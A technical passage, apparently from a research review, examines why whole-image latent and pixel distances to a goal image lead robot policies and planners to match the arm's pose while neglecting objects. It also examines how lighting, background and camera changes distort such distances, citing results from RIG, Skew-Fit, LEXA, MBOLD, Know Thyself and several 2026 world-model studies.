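Suppose now that an encoder weights arm and puck exactly equally. Put everything on a line again, with the hand at 0 cm, the puck at 20 cm and its target at 40 cm. This time the goal image shows the hand at −20 cm, on the side away from the puck. The hand moves 5 cm per step, and the reward at each step is −D, where

D = |hand + 20| + |puck − 40|.

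D starts at 40, with 20 from the hand and 20 from the puck. An episode lasts 50 steps, the length Wang and colleagues used for pushing. The distances are illustrative.

| What the hand does | D after 4 steps | D after 8 steps | Total reward over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | 40 | 40 | −2,000 |
| Goes to its pictured position and stops | 20 | 20 | −1,030 |
| Pushes the puck to its target, then goes to its pictured position | 60 | 60 | −780 |

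Pushing the puck earns the most reward over the whole episode, but it lowers the reward on the first step, while moving towards the hand position in the goal image raises it. It takes until step 17 for an agent that pushes first to earn more reward per step than one that moves its hand to that position and stays there.

The difference is larger early in training. An untrained agent moves its hand at almost every step, so it can learn from nearly every step how its actions change the hand's part of D. If the hand touches the puck in 5% of steps, only 50 of every 1,000 steps give examples of changing the puck's part. Unskilled pushes are also about as likely to move the puck away from the target as towards it, so the average gain from those 50 steps may be almost zero. The agent therefore gets a clear signal about the arm long before it gets one about the puck.

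After learning to match the arm, the agent may not learn to push the puck. Suppose the hand is in place after four steps, with 46 left. Staying there gives a total penalty of 920, while going back to push the puck and returning gives 910 if every movement is perfect. A trip that misses the puck adds 320 to the penalty. Noise in the agent's actions is much more likely to produce a failed trip than a perfect one, so early experience would teach the agent to stay. Better exploration could help, because the reward still favours a perfect push over staying.

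*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument about cosine distance, which measures the angle between two embedding vectors. According to the paper, this distance puts a large weight on both the robot and the objects, but the robot's position is much easier to match, so the resulting policies ignore objects.

Planners can have this problem even without trial-and-error learning. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) describes a cost function that sums the pixel distance to the goal image over all predicted frames. This works for one-step tasks, such as pressing a button. But when the robot has to carry an object from A to B, it usually goes straight to B, because a detour to pick up the object makes the intermediate frames less like the goal image. Xie and colleagues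 likewise found that planners using pixel or autoencoder distance moved the arm to match the goal image and neglected the task.

### When the effect shrinks or disappears

If the object covers as many pixels as the arm and has the same contrast, the pixel ratio is 1. Wang and colleagues' door-opening task comes close to this case. The agent with a whole-scene VAE finished that task about as well as the one whose reward came from an image of the object alone, but it did much worse in their other four tasks. The door also moves with the hand that pulls it, so this result can't separate the effect of size from the effect of shared motion. In their pickup task, the simulator drew a larger sphere over the small cube to make it easier to see, but the whole-scene agent still did much worse, so enlarging the object wasn't enough.

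Removing the arm from both images removes its 1,800 from the pixel error and leaves only the puck's 50. Liu and Ding tested this with 21 simulated placing tasks, rendering each scene with and without the robot. A planner using DINOv3 distance over the whole image solved three tasks with the robot visible and eight with it hidden. A planner that knew the object's true position solved 15. At least in feature space, the arm is only part of the problem. Even in the arm-free images, the distance's rank correlation with the object's true distance to the goal was at most 0.11 across six encoders, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The distance between the centres of the object's outlines reached a correlation of 0.87.

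When the hand is holding the object, or is behind it and pushing it towards its pictured position, every movement that brings the arm closer to matching the goal image does the same for the object. *Know Thyself* (2021) notes that goal images usually have to show the robot in a plausible pose for completing the task. Even with such an image, the hand can go straight to its pictured pose and miss the object.

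Sakib and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the planner a nearer target. When the target was the final goal image, the planner solved none of 72 Meta-World object episodes, even with a perfect simulator predicting the results of its actions. With the same distance measure but a target frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration, it solved 65. Over such a short stretch, matching the recorded arm pose also moves the object as in the recording. This requires a recording that includes contact with the object, which a user who supplies only a goal image may not have.

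Mendonca and colleagues recommend the cosine distance when most pixels show things the agent controls directly. Their example is a simulated walker or four-legged robot that must copy a pictured body pose, with no objects in the scene. On these tasks, the agent using this distance outperformed all the earlier methods they tested.

An agent trained with a VAE distance can still learn to move a small object. On a physical robot arm, RIG left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from its target over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for the HER baseline, which used pixel distance. Nair and colleagues measured these distances by hand, so arm error can't have affected them. RIG's whole-image embedding must therefore have kept enough information about the puck for the policy to learn to push it.

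## Recorded cases: the arm matches the picture and the object does not

Documenting a false match requires both the final latent distance and the object's true error from the same episode. Most papers publish only the object's error and describe the arm's behaviour from pictures or videos of the trained policy, so the reader has to infer that the latent distance was small. An agent may also leave the object alone because it never learned to push, even when the reward is correct. The published cases differ in how well they rule out this explanation.

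### Skew-Fit and the puck behind a hurdle

Wang and colleagues give the most explicit description of an arm matching its goal image. They tested Skew-Fit, a successor of RIG that trains its VAE more heavily on rarely seen images so that the practice goals cover more of the scene. In two of their simulated pushing tasks, hurdles on the table restrict where the puck can go. In Hurdle-Bottom, the arm and puck start in the top right corner, and the puck's target is in a corridor on the left, beyond a middle hurdle. Hurdle-Top flips the middle hurdle, so the arm has to push the puck from the bottom of the image towards the top, hiding most of the puck on the way.

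The goal pictures always show the puck in the left corridor and the hand in the right one, at least 10 cm apart by the coordinates in the paper's appendix. In Hurdle-Top, the hand starts 4 to 10 cm from its pictured position, while the puck starts at least 12 cm from its own, with the hurdle in the way. An agent can therefore match the arm to the picture with one short movement, but to push the puck it has to move the arm away from its pictured pose and then back.

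Skew-Fit did especially badly on these two tasks. According to the paper's text, when the picture shows the arm and the puck in different places, the trained policy "always aligns the arm instead of the puck". The caption to the example images uses "often", which is the safer reading because Wang and colleagues give no count of episodes.

In the ordinary pushing task, without hurdles, the pictured hand can be anywhere in a 20 by 10 cm box inside the puck's 30 by 20 cm box, so some goal pictures show the hand next to the puck. Skew-Fit's published average puck error on that task, which Mendonca and colleagues reprint, is 4.9 cm, against 7.7 cm for RIG. If the targets are spread evenly over the box, an untouched puck ends about 9.7 cm from its target on average. Compared with doing nothing, RIG therefore reduced the error by roughly 2 cm and Skew-Fit by roughly 5 cm, so Skew-Fit could learn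 to push when the layout was easier.

Weak exploration could explain part of the failure with hurdles, since getting a puck round an obstacle takes a long run of good pushes. Wang and colleagues' agent, ROLL, did align the puck. In their tests, it uses the same learning algorithm as Skew-Fit and relabels old steps in a similar way, but it takes its reward from an image of the object alone. However, ROLL also draws its practice goals from its object encoder, which Wang and colleagues trained on 2,000 images with the object placed at random around the scene. Skew-Fit's encoder started from 2,000 images of an arm moving at random, and probably few of them showed the puck beyond the hurdle. ROLL therefore began with images of puck positions that Skew-Fit had to discover by pushing.

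When Wang and colleagues put a whole-scene encoder back into ROLL, it stopped learning altogether on Hurdle-Top. That swap removes both the object-only reward and the better practice goals, so it can't show which mattered more.

### Latent distance plotted against true object distance

To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues compared both rewards with the object's true distance from its position in the goal image. For each of their five tasks, they took a set of camera images and one goal image, and plotted each image's latent distance from the goal against the true distance. For the door-opening task, the true distance is the difference in the door's angle. They made the plots once with the whole-scene VAE and once with the encoder that sees only the object.

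If the latent distance follows the object, it rises steadily from left to right in such a plot. A false match would appear at the lower right, where the object is far away but the latent distance is small. The object encoder's distance followed the true distance more closely in all five tasks, but Wang and colleagues judge this from the plots and give no correlation coefficient.

The horizontal axis records only the object. If the arm's position varied from image to image, as it would in images from the agent's own episodes, two images with the puck in the same place could have very different scene-latent distances. A related check in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* suggests that the arm causes much of the scatter. The paper maps the distance from each image to a fixed goal image as the object moves around the table and a simulated arm stays in one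 position. With the arm still, even plain pixel error was low when the object was near its target, though it was also low in one region where the arm hid the object. The two checks used different scenes and different distances, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Wang and colleagues' plot is direct evidence that the scene VAE gives a poor reward for moving objects, but it doesn't come from the failed hurdle episodes. For those, the paper reports the object's error but not the final latent distance, so it is an inference that the agent was near its best possible score when the arm was aligned and the puck was not. The misplaced puck may instead have added noticeably to the latent distance, and Skew-Fit may never have found a way to reduce it.

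### One agent trained with two distances

Mendonca and colleagues made a tighter comparison by changing only the distance measure. Their agent, LEXA, learns a world model from camera images and trains two policies on that model's predictions. An explorer seeks out situations that the model can't yet predict well, and an achiever practises reaching images that the agent has already seen. One version rewards the achiever for a small cosine distance to the goal image, and the other for a small temporal distance, which is a learned estimate of the number of steps left to reach it.

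The tests of both versions used four sets of goal images. In the kitchen, a simulated Franka arm has to change the state of objects such as a kettle, light switch or cabinet door. The bins task has a Sawyer arm, two bins and two blocks. The other two sets show only body poses, for a four-legged robot and a two-legged walker. The table gives the percentage of goals achieved, averaged over three training runs, and includes results for four earlier methods.

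| Goal images | LEXA, cosine distance | LEXA, temporal distance | DDL | DIAYN | GCSL | Skew-Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 6.02 | 37.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Bins and blocks | 45.83 | 69.44 | 35.42 | 13.69 | 7.94 | 15.77 |
| Quadruped poses | 56.11 | 31.39 | 22.50 | 13.81 | 15.83 | 5.52 |
| Walker poses | 73.06 | 36.72 | 40.00 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.01 |

The temporal version did about six times as well as the cosine version in the kitchen and about 1.5 times as well with the blocks. On the body poses, the cosine version achieved nearly twice as many goals as the temporal version. If the cosine version were simply a weaker learner, it should have done worse there too. The results fit the explanation that cosine distance works when the task involves only the robot's body and fails when the task depends on an object.

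The average for the bins probably understates the gap on goals that involve objects, because some of the goals only require the arm to reach a position, and an agent that matches the arm succeeds on those. The cosine version handled the simple goals, and most of the gap came from the three tasks that involve both blocks.

The kitchen result has a second possible cause. Mendonca and colleagues note that the kitchen has many more objects than the bins and that they are harder to see than the blocks, so the embedding might have failed to encode them, as a VAE can fail to encode a small puck. But the temporal version also computes its distance from image embeddings made by the same kind of world model, and it made progress on four of the six basic kitchen tasks. For the objects in those tasks, at least, the embeddings contained information that a trained distance could use.

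The table doesn't show how close the failed episodes came to the goal embedding. For the kitchen and block-moving goals, Mendonca and colleagues judged each episode by where the objects ended up, and they don't report the final cosine similarity or the arm's final position. They argue from how cosine distance works that it produces policies that ignore objects, and the success rates support this.

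One of the other methods, DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"), did show arm matching directly. DIAYN learns a set of skills that lead to recognisably different states. Given a goal image, a trained predictor guesses which skill would produce it. DIAYN could reach simple arm positions, but on harder tasks such as pushing it matched only the robot arm in the goal image. It doesn't compute a distance between the current image and the goal, so a false match in latent distance can't be the cause. A likely explanation is that the arm's pose is enough to tell most skills apart, so learning about the object would improve the predictor's guesses very little.

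### How much exploration explains in LEXA's results

Among the four earlier methods in the table, neither a temporal distance nor a good explorer was enough alone to achieve the kitchen goals. DDL (dynamic distance learning) learns a temporal distance, as LEXA does, but has no separate explorer, and it achieved none of the goals. Mendonca and colleagues gave DIAYN and GCSL (goal-conditioned supervised learning, which imitates actions that led to a goal) the same type of explorer as LEXA, and neither method achieved any.

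Both versions of LEXA have an explorer with the same objective, so exploration can't account for the whole gap between them, though it may account for some of it. Half of the new data comes from the explorer and half from the achiever's own attempts. A cosine achiever that neglects objects would record fewer contacts with them, so the next round of training would have less contact data to learn from, but the choice of distance would still be the original cause.

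Mendonca and colleagues attribute Skew-Fit's poor results to exploration, whereas Wang and colleagues attribute them to its reward. The walker result supports the exploration explanation, or some other weakness, because Skew-Fit achieved only 0.01% of the poses in a scene with no object to neglect. The hurdle results support the reward explanation, because the arm reliably went where the picture showed it. Both explanations could be right because the tasks differ, but Skew-Fit's failure on an object task is weak evidence that it matched the arm unless someone also checked where the arm went.

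Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations*, point out that when a goal has several objects, a reward computed from one vector for the whole scene requires the agent to move them all into place at once. They found this hard for current reinforcement learning algorithms even when the agent received a true description of the scene with its parts separated, so the difficulty did not come from an encoder. Their agent, SMORL, attempts the objects in the goal image one at a time.

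Zadaianchuk and colleagues' argument gives the arm no special role, so it doesn't add a case of arm matching. It does imply that leaving a second block untouched isn't enough to show that an agent's embedding favours the arm. In LEXA's comparison, both versions faced the same two-block goals, so the difficulty that Zadaianchuk and colleagues describe can't by itself explain why the temporal version did better on those goals.

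### Two planners with the same data

When two agents learn from the same fixed recordings, differences in exploration can't explain a gap in their performance. *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* compares planners trained this way. Its method, MBOLD, uses a network to predict the camera images that would follow a series of actions, and scores those images with a learned estimate of the steps remaining to the goal. The comparison planner uses the same network and search but scores the predicted images by their pixel error from the goal image.

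The experimenters trained both planners on 1,000 existing recordings of a drawer and gave each ten trials per task on a physical Franka arm. They judged success by the drawer's final position alone.

| Task | Learned step estimate | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Close the drawer | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The paper singles out closing as the task that the arm can't complete just by moving to its pictured position. MBOLD closed the drawer seven times and the pixel planner never did. If the two planners were equally good at closing, a gap of seven to zero in either direction would occur about three times in a thousand. A gap of eight to five could easily be chance. In separate trials where the goal only required the arm to reach a position, the pixel planner was more accurate, ending 6.6 cm from the goal on average against 14 cm for MBOLD.

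The experimenters also measured the arm and the object separately in simulation. They suspected that a learned estimate of the number of steps between two images would favour the arm as well, because the arm's position is a strong clue to that number. To counter this, they added training pairs in which the arm had nearly the same pose but the images came from different points in the data, so the objects were likely to be in different places. They trained a second version without those pairs and tested both on 100 goals that involved moving an object, with five training runs for each version.

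The planner brought the arm within 5 cm of its pictured position in 83.4% of trials without the extra pairs and 64.4% with them. But the extra pairs improved success at moving the object on all the pushing tasks, and most on the "hard" goals, which show the arm at a distance from the object, so that the robot has to push and then withdraw. When the goals required only arm movement, the two versions were about equally accurate, at 89.2% with the extra pairs and 91.6% without. The biased estimate's advantage in arm accuracy therefore came mainly from the episodes where an object also needed moving.

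Mendonca and colleagues expect a temporal distance to depend little on the arm, because the arm can move far in a few steps. The MBOLD result shows that this isn't always so. The training data may explain the difference. In random movement, such as MBOLD's simulated recordings, the arm moves nearly all the time and the object rarely does, so the time between two images is reflected mostly in how far the arm has moved. LEXA trains its distance on attempts by its own achiever, which improves during training and should move objects more often.

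These measurements come closer to documenting a false match than the hurdle pictures do, because they include the true errors of both the arm and the object. They still leave out the planner's final score. A planner that looks 13 steps ahead might also stop at the arm's pictured pose because pushing the object and withdrawing the arm takes more steps than that, even if the result would score better on its distance measure.

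### A parked pusher in a 2026 planner

The same behaviour appears in recent planners. Sakib and colleagues tested LeWorldModel, a system that predicts future embeddings, on Push-T, a simulated task in which a pusher must push a T-shaped block to a pictured position and angle. When the goal was 150 steps away, the planner succeeded in 5% of episodes. It often stopped the pusher and left the block behind.

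They then checked what the latent distance could distinguish in recorded data. For a given goal, they took pairs of neighbouring recorded states and measured how often the one with the smaller latent distance was closer to the goal, where chance is 0.5. When closeness was measured by the number of recorded moves needed to reach the goal, the score was 0.91 one move away and 0.74 six moves away. When it was measured by the block's true progress, the score was 0.54. Testing only whether the distance pointed in the right overall direction would not have revealed the problem.

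This is evidence about the score itself, as is the earlier measurement that the score penalizes a misplaced hand more than a misplaced object. Both results come from states that were recorded or placed by hand, and the paper doesn't give the final latent distance in the episodes with a parked pusher. Exploration during testing plays no part, because the model was already trained and frozen. Errors in its predictions could have contributed to the failures on Push-T, but they can't explain those on Meta-World, where the planner used a perfect simulator and solved none of 72 episodes.

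### A planner that hides the arm

*Know Thyself* reports a variant in which the goal picture contains no arm. The test used a simulated Fetch robot, a table with three objects and goal images made by moving one object 10 cm. The planner could run the simulator, so it predicted the effect of each action exactly. It succeeded if the object was within 1 cm of its target after five actions. Over 100 trials, a planner that minimized pixel error succeeded in 16%. It moved the robot out of the scene, since a visible arm was the largest difference from the picture. When the error excluded the pixels that the robot covered, the same search succeeded in 95%.

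Neither exploration nor prediction errors can explain that gap, since nothing had to be learned and the simulator was exact. The search was also strong enough, because it found the right pushes once the cost changed. Of all the published cases, this one most cleanly isolates the effect of the distance measure, though the distance is measured in pixels rather than in an embedding.

The paper also plots the pixel cost along a sequence of images in which the robot does push the object to its target. The cost does not fall during the push, and maps of the pixel differences show high values around the robot, so a successful episode can receive a poor score. The paper doesn't list the final cost in the failed episodes, but once the arm has left the picture, little besides the object can contribute to the pixel error.

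The same thing happened with learned predictions. The experimenters trained a prediction model on one robot, the WidowX200, and used it to plan for others. When the planner's cost function was pixel error, it tended to pull the arm back towards its base, and it succeeded in none of 20 pushes with a simulated Fetch and none of 30 with a physical Franka. With the same model and a cost function that ignored the robot's pixels, it succeeded in 18 of 20 and 22 of 30. The planner was also given five goal pictures that showed a human arm in place of the robot's. It reached all five goals when the cost function ignored the robot's pixels and none with pixel error.

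According to *Know Thyself*, an earlier method called Goal-Aware Prediction improved control on one robot by training an embedding to focus on the parts of the image that differ between the current scene and the goal. That supports the idea that whole-image distances give too much weight to irrelevant details. The result is less useful as an example of arm matching, because the arm usually differs between the two images too.

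Pixel error worked better on the WidowX200, the robot that had supplied the training data. In the same pushing test, a conventional planner using pixel error succeeded in 86 of 100 trials, and the robot-aware planner in 92. When the task was to pick up a block and place it, they succeeded in 9 and 11 of 20 trials. The goal pictures again left out the robot, and the success threshold was the same 5 cm that the conventional planner had failed to meet in all 20 pushes with the Fetch.

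Part of that drop came from a prediction model that had not been trained on the Fetch, but that can't be the whole reason, because a model built to transfer between robots also failed in all 20 trials until the cost function changed. The WidowX200 may have filled less of the frame or been less able to move out of it. The paper doesn't test either possibility, so a builder can't rely on either robot's results to predict whether a pixel cost will work on a different arm.

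## When lighting, background or camera position changes the distance

Most of the tests described so far kept the light, background and camera the same for the goal photograph and the episode. In practice, the user may take the photograph in the morning and run the robot in the evening, or someone may bump the camera in between. These nuisance changes are irrelevant to the task, but they alter the pixels and usually the embedding too.

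Sensitivity to lighting, background or camera position can lead to two opposite errors. One is a missed success, where the puck is on its target but the scene's embedding is far from the goal's because the lamp is different. The other is a false match, where the puck is in the wrong place but the embeddings are close because nearly everything else matches the goal photograph. Loosening the threshold to accept missed successes also lets in more false matches.

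### One scene under two lamps

The earlier example used an 84 by 84 pixel image with a 900-pixel arm and a 25-pixel puck, each one unit brighter than the table. Suppose the user photographs the goal under lamp A, and lamp B makes all 7,056 pixels 0.1 units brighter. Switching to lamp B adds 0.01 per pixel to the squared error, or 70.6 in total, whereas a misplaced puck adds only 50. If the arm stays in its pictured pose, the finished scene under lamp B is further from the goal photograph than the unfinished scene under lamp A. A threshold of 25 rejects both scenes, and raising it to 75 accepts both.

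How an encoder represents the lamp depends on its training images. Suppose the linear VAE from earlier, with βσ² = 1, learns from images taken half under each lamp. Brightness then varies along one direction with λ = 7,056 × 0.0025 ≈ 17.6, since a value equally often 0 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.0025. Each of the arm's five directions has λ = 150, and each of the puck's 19 has λ = 1.25. The VAE needs 25 coordinates to keep them all. If it has only six, it keeps the five arm directions and the lamp, and leaves out the puck.

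| Scene compared with the goal photograph | Squared pixel error | Squared distance, 25 coordinates | Squared distance, six coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck on target, lamp A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puck on target, lamp B | 70.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Puck misplaced, lamp A | 50 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Puck misplaced, lamp B | 120.6 | 11.8 | 3.8 |

With the longer embedding, the finished scene is closer to the goal than the unfinished one, even under the other lamp. The shorter embedding makes both errors, and no distance threshold can fix them. Without lamp B in the training data, the sixth coordinate would have encoded the puck, so training on more varied lighting made this encoder worse.

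Brightening the whole image evenly would not change the embedding from a linear VAE trained only under lamp A, because the patterns it learns for the arm and puck each sum to zero over the image. A lamp that lit one side of the table would still shift the embedding. Neither result is guaranteed with a deep encoder.

If lamp B stays on for the whole episode, it adds 70.6 to the squared pixel error of every scene. The agent can still tell which of two scenes is better, but not whether the task is done. With the unsquared distance that RIG uses as a reward, the gap between the finished and unfinished scenes shrinks from 7.1 to 2.6, so the puck's position affects the reward less.

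If the camera moves after the user takes the goal photograph, matching the photograph puts the puck in the wrong place. Suppose the 8 cm puck is five pixels wide, so each pixel covers 1.6 cm of table, and the camera's movement shifts the image by three pixels. On a plain table, an agent that puts the arm and puck at their pixel positions in the photograph gets a squared error of zero, but the puck is 4.8 cm from its target, outside the 4 cm tolerance. Putting them in the correct positions gives a squared error of 210.

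### A robust policy is not a robust distance

A goal distance is robust if, after a change in lighting, background or camera position, it still scores finished scenes as closer to the goal than unfinished ones, by a large enough margin. A policy is robust if it still does the task after the change. A trained policy no longer uses the distance that served as its reward, so it may succeed against a new background that would have made the distance unreliable, or fail where the distance would still have been accurate. A planner uses the distance throughout the task, but it can also fail because of errors in its prediction model.

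Many published robustness figures concern only policies and don't measure the distance to a goal image. *DeltaWAM* (2026), for example, reports success rates on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with altered scenes. Its policy succeeded in 66.9% of trials with a changed camera and 84.2% with changed lighting. An older policy, π0, succeeded in 13.8% and 85.0%, so moving the camera hurt it much more than changing the lighting did.

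*ST-WAM* (2026) describes two robot models that generate video of what will happen next. When the background or lighting changed, their predicted videos drifted back towards the look of the training scenes. A planner that measured the distance between those frames and a goal photograph would be using a scene that looked different from the one in front of the robot.

### Training on several backgrounds

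Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs*, set out formally what a background-proof encoder has to do. In their model, a task state s and an environmental factor, such as the tabletop or backdrop, together produce each image, and the image always determines s. Let x^e(s) be the image of state s in environment e. An encoder Φ is perfectly aligned if

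Φ(x^e(s)) = Φ(x^e′(s′)) exactly when s = s′.

The agent will miss successes if the same state has different embeddings in different environments, and it will accept false matches if different states share an embedding.

The PA-SF agent adds this idea to Skew-Fit. It repeats a sequence of actions from one environment in the others, which produces nearly the same states against different backgrounds. One loss term pulls the average features of these matched images together. Another pushes apart the embeddings of images drawn at random from a single environment. The VAE's decoder also receives the environment's number, so it can rebuild the image without the embedding having to encode the background.

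Han and colleagues trained each agent in three environments with a simulated Sawyer arm and tested it in new ones, some with moving video behind the arm. In the pushing task, only the tabletop texture changed. Distances are in centimetres and the door angle is in radians.

| Agent | Reach: hand error | Door: angle error | Push: puck error | Pickup: object error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew-Fit | 11.1 | 0.194 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
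| Skew-Fit with data augmentation | 10.5 | 0.162 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| PA-SF | 7.6 | 0.106 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Skew-Fit trained and tested in a single environment | 5.5 | 0.057 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

Skew-Fit's 8.6 cm error on unfamiliar tabletops is only slightly better than the roughly 9.7 cm error from not touching the puck, if the goals were spread as in the original pushing task.

These are policy results, because the agents had finished learning before the test. Han and colleagues measured the embedding separately, with what they call the latent error rate:

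E[ ‖Φ(x^e(s)) − Φ(x^e₀(s))‖ / ‖Φ(x^e(s))‖ ]

The error rate is the average relative change in the embedding when the same state appears in a reference environment e₀ instead. In the training environments, it was almost zero for PA-SF and large for Skew-Fit. Skew-Fit still performed well there, so good performance on the training backgrounds didn't show that its encoder ignored them. In the unseen versions of the door task, the variants with lower error rates also opened the door more accurately.

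The rate measures only missed successes, so an encoder that gave every image the same non-zero embedding would get a perfect score of zero. Han and colleagues checked for this kind of collapse by looking at the VAE's reconstructions.

A correct distance also doesn't guarantee a robust policy. In the same comparison, two rival methods, MISA and DBC, received the true distance to the goal as their reward and still did worse than plain Skew-Fit in all four tasks.

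### Using the first image as context

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, dealt with scenes whose appearance changes from one episode to the next. Their simulated puck has a new random colour in every episode, and an agent can't make a blue puck match a picture of a red one. Their VAE takes the first image of the episode as context. It stores the context in a vector z_c at no cost, while the KL penalty applies only to a second vector, z_t. The cheapest solution is to put everything that stays the same during an episode into z_c and only the changes into z_t. The current embedding and the goal embedding share the same z_c, so it cancels:

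‖(z_t, z_c) − (z_g, z_c)‖ = ‖z_t − z_g‖.

In the multi-coloured pushing task, ordinary RIG never improved on its initial random policy, while the new agent, CC-RIG, came close to the performance of an oracle given the true positions. Part of CC-RIG's gain came from better practice goals, because it generates only pictures that contain the current puck.

The group also trained a physical Sawyer arm on about three hours of random interaction with 20 objects. After each test they measured the two latent distances, the pixel distance between hand-labelled object centres, and the physical error.

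| Agent | Context-VAE distance | Ordinary VAE distance | Object centres in the image (pixels) | Object error (cm, median of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIG | 2.37 | 2.41 | 93.9 | 17.1 |
| CC-RIG | 1.66 | 2.17 | 56.8 | 14.0 |
| CC-RIG, unfamiliar objects | 1.51 | 1.91 | 53.1 | 11.5 |

All four measures rank the agents in the same order. From the first row to the second, though, the distance between object centres in the image fell by 40%, the context-VAE distance by 30% and the ordinary VAE distance by only 10%. The ordinary distance therefore changed little despite a large improvement in the object's final position. These percentages are rough because results varied widely between trials.

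To cope with changing daylight, Nair and colleagues applied random colour changes to pairs made up of the first image and a later one. If both images in a pair received the same change, as the description suggests, the model learned to treat brightness as part of the context. That helps when the goal photograph and the episode are both from the morning. It wouldn't teach the encoder to ignore the difference in brightness between a morning photograph and an evening episode, because the context comes only from the evening image.

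The model can also treat an object as part of the context. If the robot rarely touches the puck in the training data, the puck's position seldom changes within an episode, and the model gains little by storing it in z_t. The distance might then barely change when the puck moves.

### A distance that ignores chosen image changes

Random changes to the training images are known as data augmentation. Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, build the invariance into the encoder's loss. The encoder receives a randomly altered image f(o), but the decoder has to rebuild the unaltered image o. The cheapest embedding therefore leaves out whatever f changed. A second network must also predict the next embedding from the current one and the robot's action, which encourages states a few moves apart to have nearby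 embeddings. The distance is

d = ‖E(f(o₁)) − E(f(o₂))‖.

The agent compares its camera image with frames from a few successful demonstrations instead of a single goal picture. It earns extra reward when the latent distance to the nearest frame is within a threshold. The program sets this threshold to the average distance between consecutive demonstration frames and recomputes it as the encoder changes. Latent thresholds usually have no natural unit, but this one corresponds to roughly one step of movement.

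Zhao and colleagues tested the distance on three positions in a simulated maze. The true distance from position a was 0.5 to position b and 2.0 to position c.

| Distance | a to b | a to c | Ratio (true value 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 4.102 | 4.178 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.180 | 0.0153 | 11.8 |
| Their distance | 1.092 | 2.255 | 0.48 |

The ordinary VAE put the farther position almost twelve times closer, an error that can make an unfinished task look finished. But this test used no augmentation, so it shows the movement model's contribution, not whether lighting affects the distance. The agent also learned three tasks on a physical Franka arm, reaching 100% success on each within a few hours. Its training combined the distance with several other techniques, so those results don't isolate the effect of augmentation either.

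### Pretrained encoders in altered scenes

In published tests, the background strongly affected the embeddings of large pretrained encoders, even though these encoders had been trained on images with varied lighting. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, rendered three states of a simulated maze against three backgrounds and plotted their DINOv2 embeddings. Images of the same state lay far apart along the direction in which the embeddings varied most, and the background determined their positions. Background and layout also dominated the direction of greatest variation in two related encoders, SimDINOv2 and iBOT.

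DINO-WM, a planner that predicts DINOv2 features, succeeded on 80% of start and goal pairs with the training background and 48% with a strong colour gradient, with 50 pairs tested per background. Moving dots in the maze hardly changed its success rate.

In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) found a much larger drop when they re-implemented DINO-WM for Push-T. Success was 94% in the normal scene, 10% with a new background colour and 18 to 20% with new object colours. Colour may not be the main cause. In the normal scene, success was only 12% when the goals came from a randomly moving agent, and the paper doesn't say which goals the altered scenes used. Success was between 4% and 20% for every alteration, including one to the pusher's velocity, and a shared cause such as harder goals would produce that pattern.

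A later study, *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026), supports a milder reading. It reports that DINO-WM's performance dropped only moderately on Push-T when the objects looked different, and little under any visual change in a simulated cube task. The performance of LeWorldModel, whose encoder learns from scratch, collapsed when the Push-T objects changed appearance. A new background colour on Push-T hurt every model tested.

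All three studies measure planning success, and the altered images also enter the planner's prediction model, so the drops in success can't be attributed to the goal distance alone.

In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) applied six kinds of corruption, including brightness changes, to video clips of people handling objects. They compared the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted embeddings with the accuracy of a small classifier that names the action. VideoPrism's similarity stayed close to 1 even under the strongest corruption, but it lost the most accuracy. V-JEPA 2.1 had a lower similarity and kept the most accuracy. In a harsher test that removed patches of the video, VideoPrism's similarity stayed above 0.98 while its accuracy fell to 2.7%, against 46.1% for V-JEPA 2.1.

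VideoPrism's embeddings stay similar when images are degraded, so a finished task would still score close to its goal picture. But they lose much of the information that separates one action from another, so an unfinished task might score close too. V-JEPA 2.1 keeps that information, but its embeddings shift, so a plain distance to a clean goal photograph would grow. These predictions are inferred from action-recognition results, because Alrasheed and colleagues didn't measure distances to goals. In their planning test, only the V-JEPA encoders kept a usable success rate with degraded images.

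A related model, *UniJEPA* (2026), is designed to keep brightness information in its embeddings. Given an image and a brightness change, it predicts an embedding whose nearest neighbours show that change. A distance over the whole embedding would therefore include differences in lighting.

### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to keep the lighting and camera position constant by shutting out daylight and bolting down the camera mount, though the agent may then work only at that bench. In the two-lamp example, this removes the 70.6 due to the change of lamp, but differences in the arm's position can still outweigh differences in the puck's.

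Retaking the goal photograph corrects for changes in lighting, background and camera position all at once, provided nothing changes again before the robot finishes. Someone has to do the task by hand first, which is reasonable if the robot will then repeat it a hundred times but pointless if it will do it only once.

*Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) replaces the observed goal with an embedding that a small network predicts from the target's coordinates. The network also uses the current embedding when the target leaves part of the scene open, such as the arm's pose. Planning towards this predicted goal worked about as well as planning towards an observed one. It also held up better when the sensor was noisier at deployment than in training, because the noise affected the current observation but not the goal. The observations were 3D points instead of photographs, and the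 user has to know the target's coordinates, which goal images were meant to make unnecessary.

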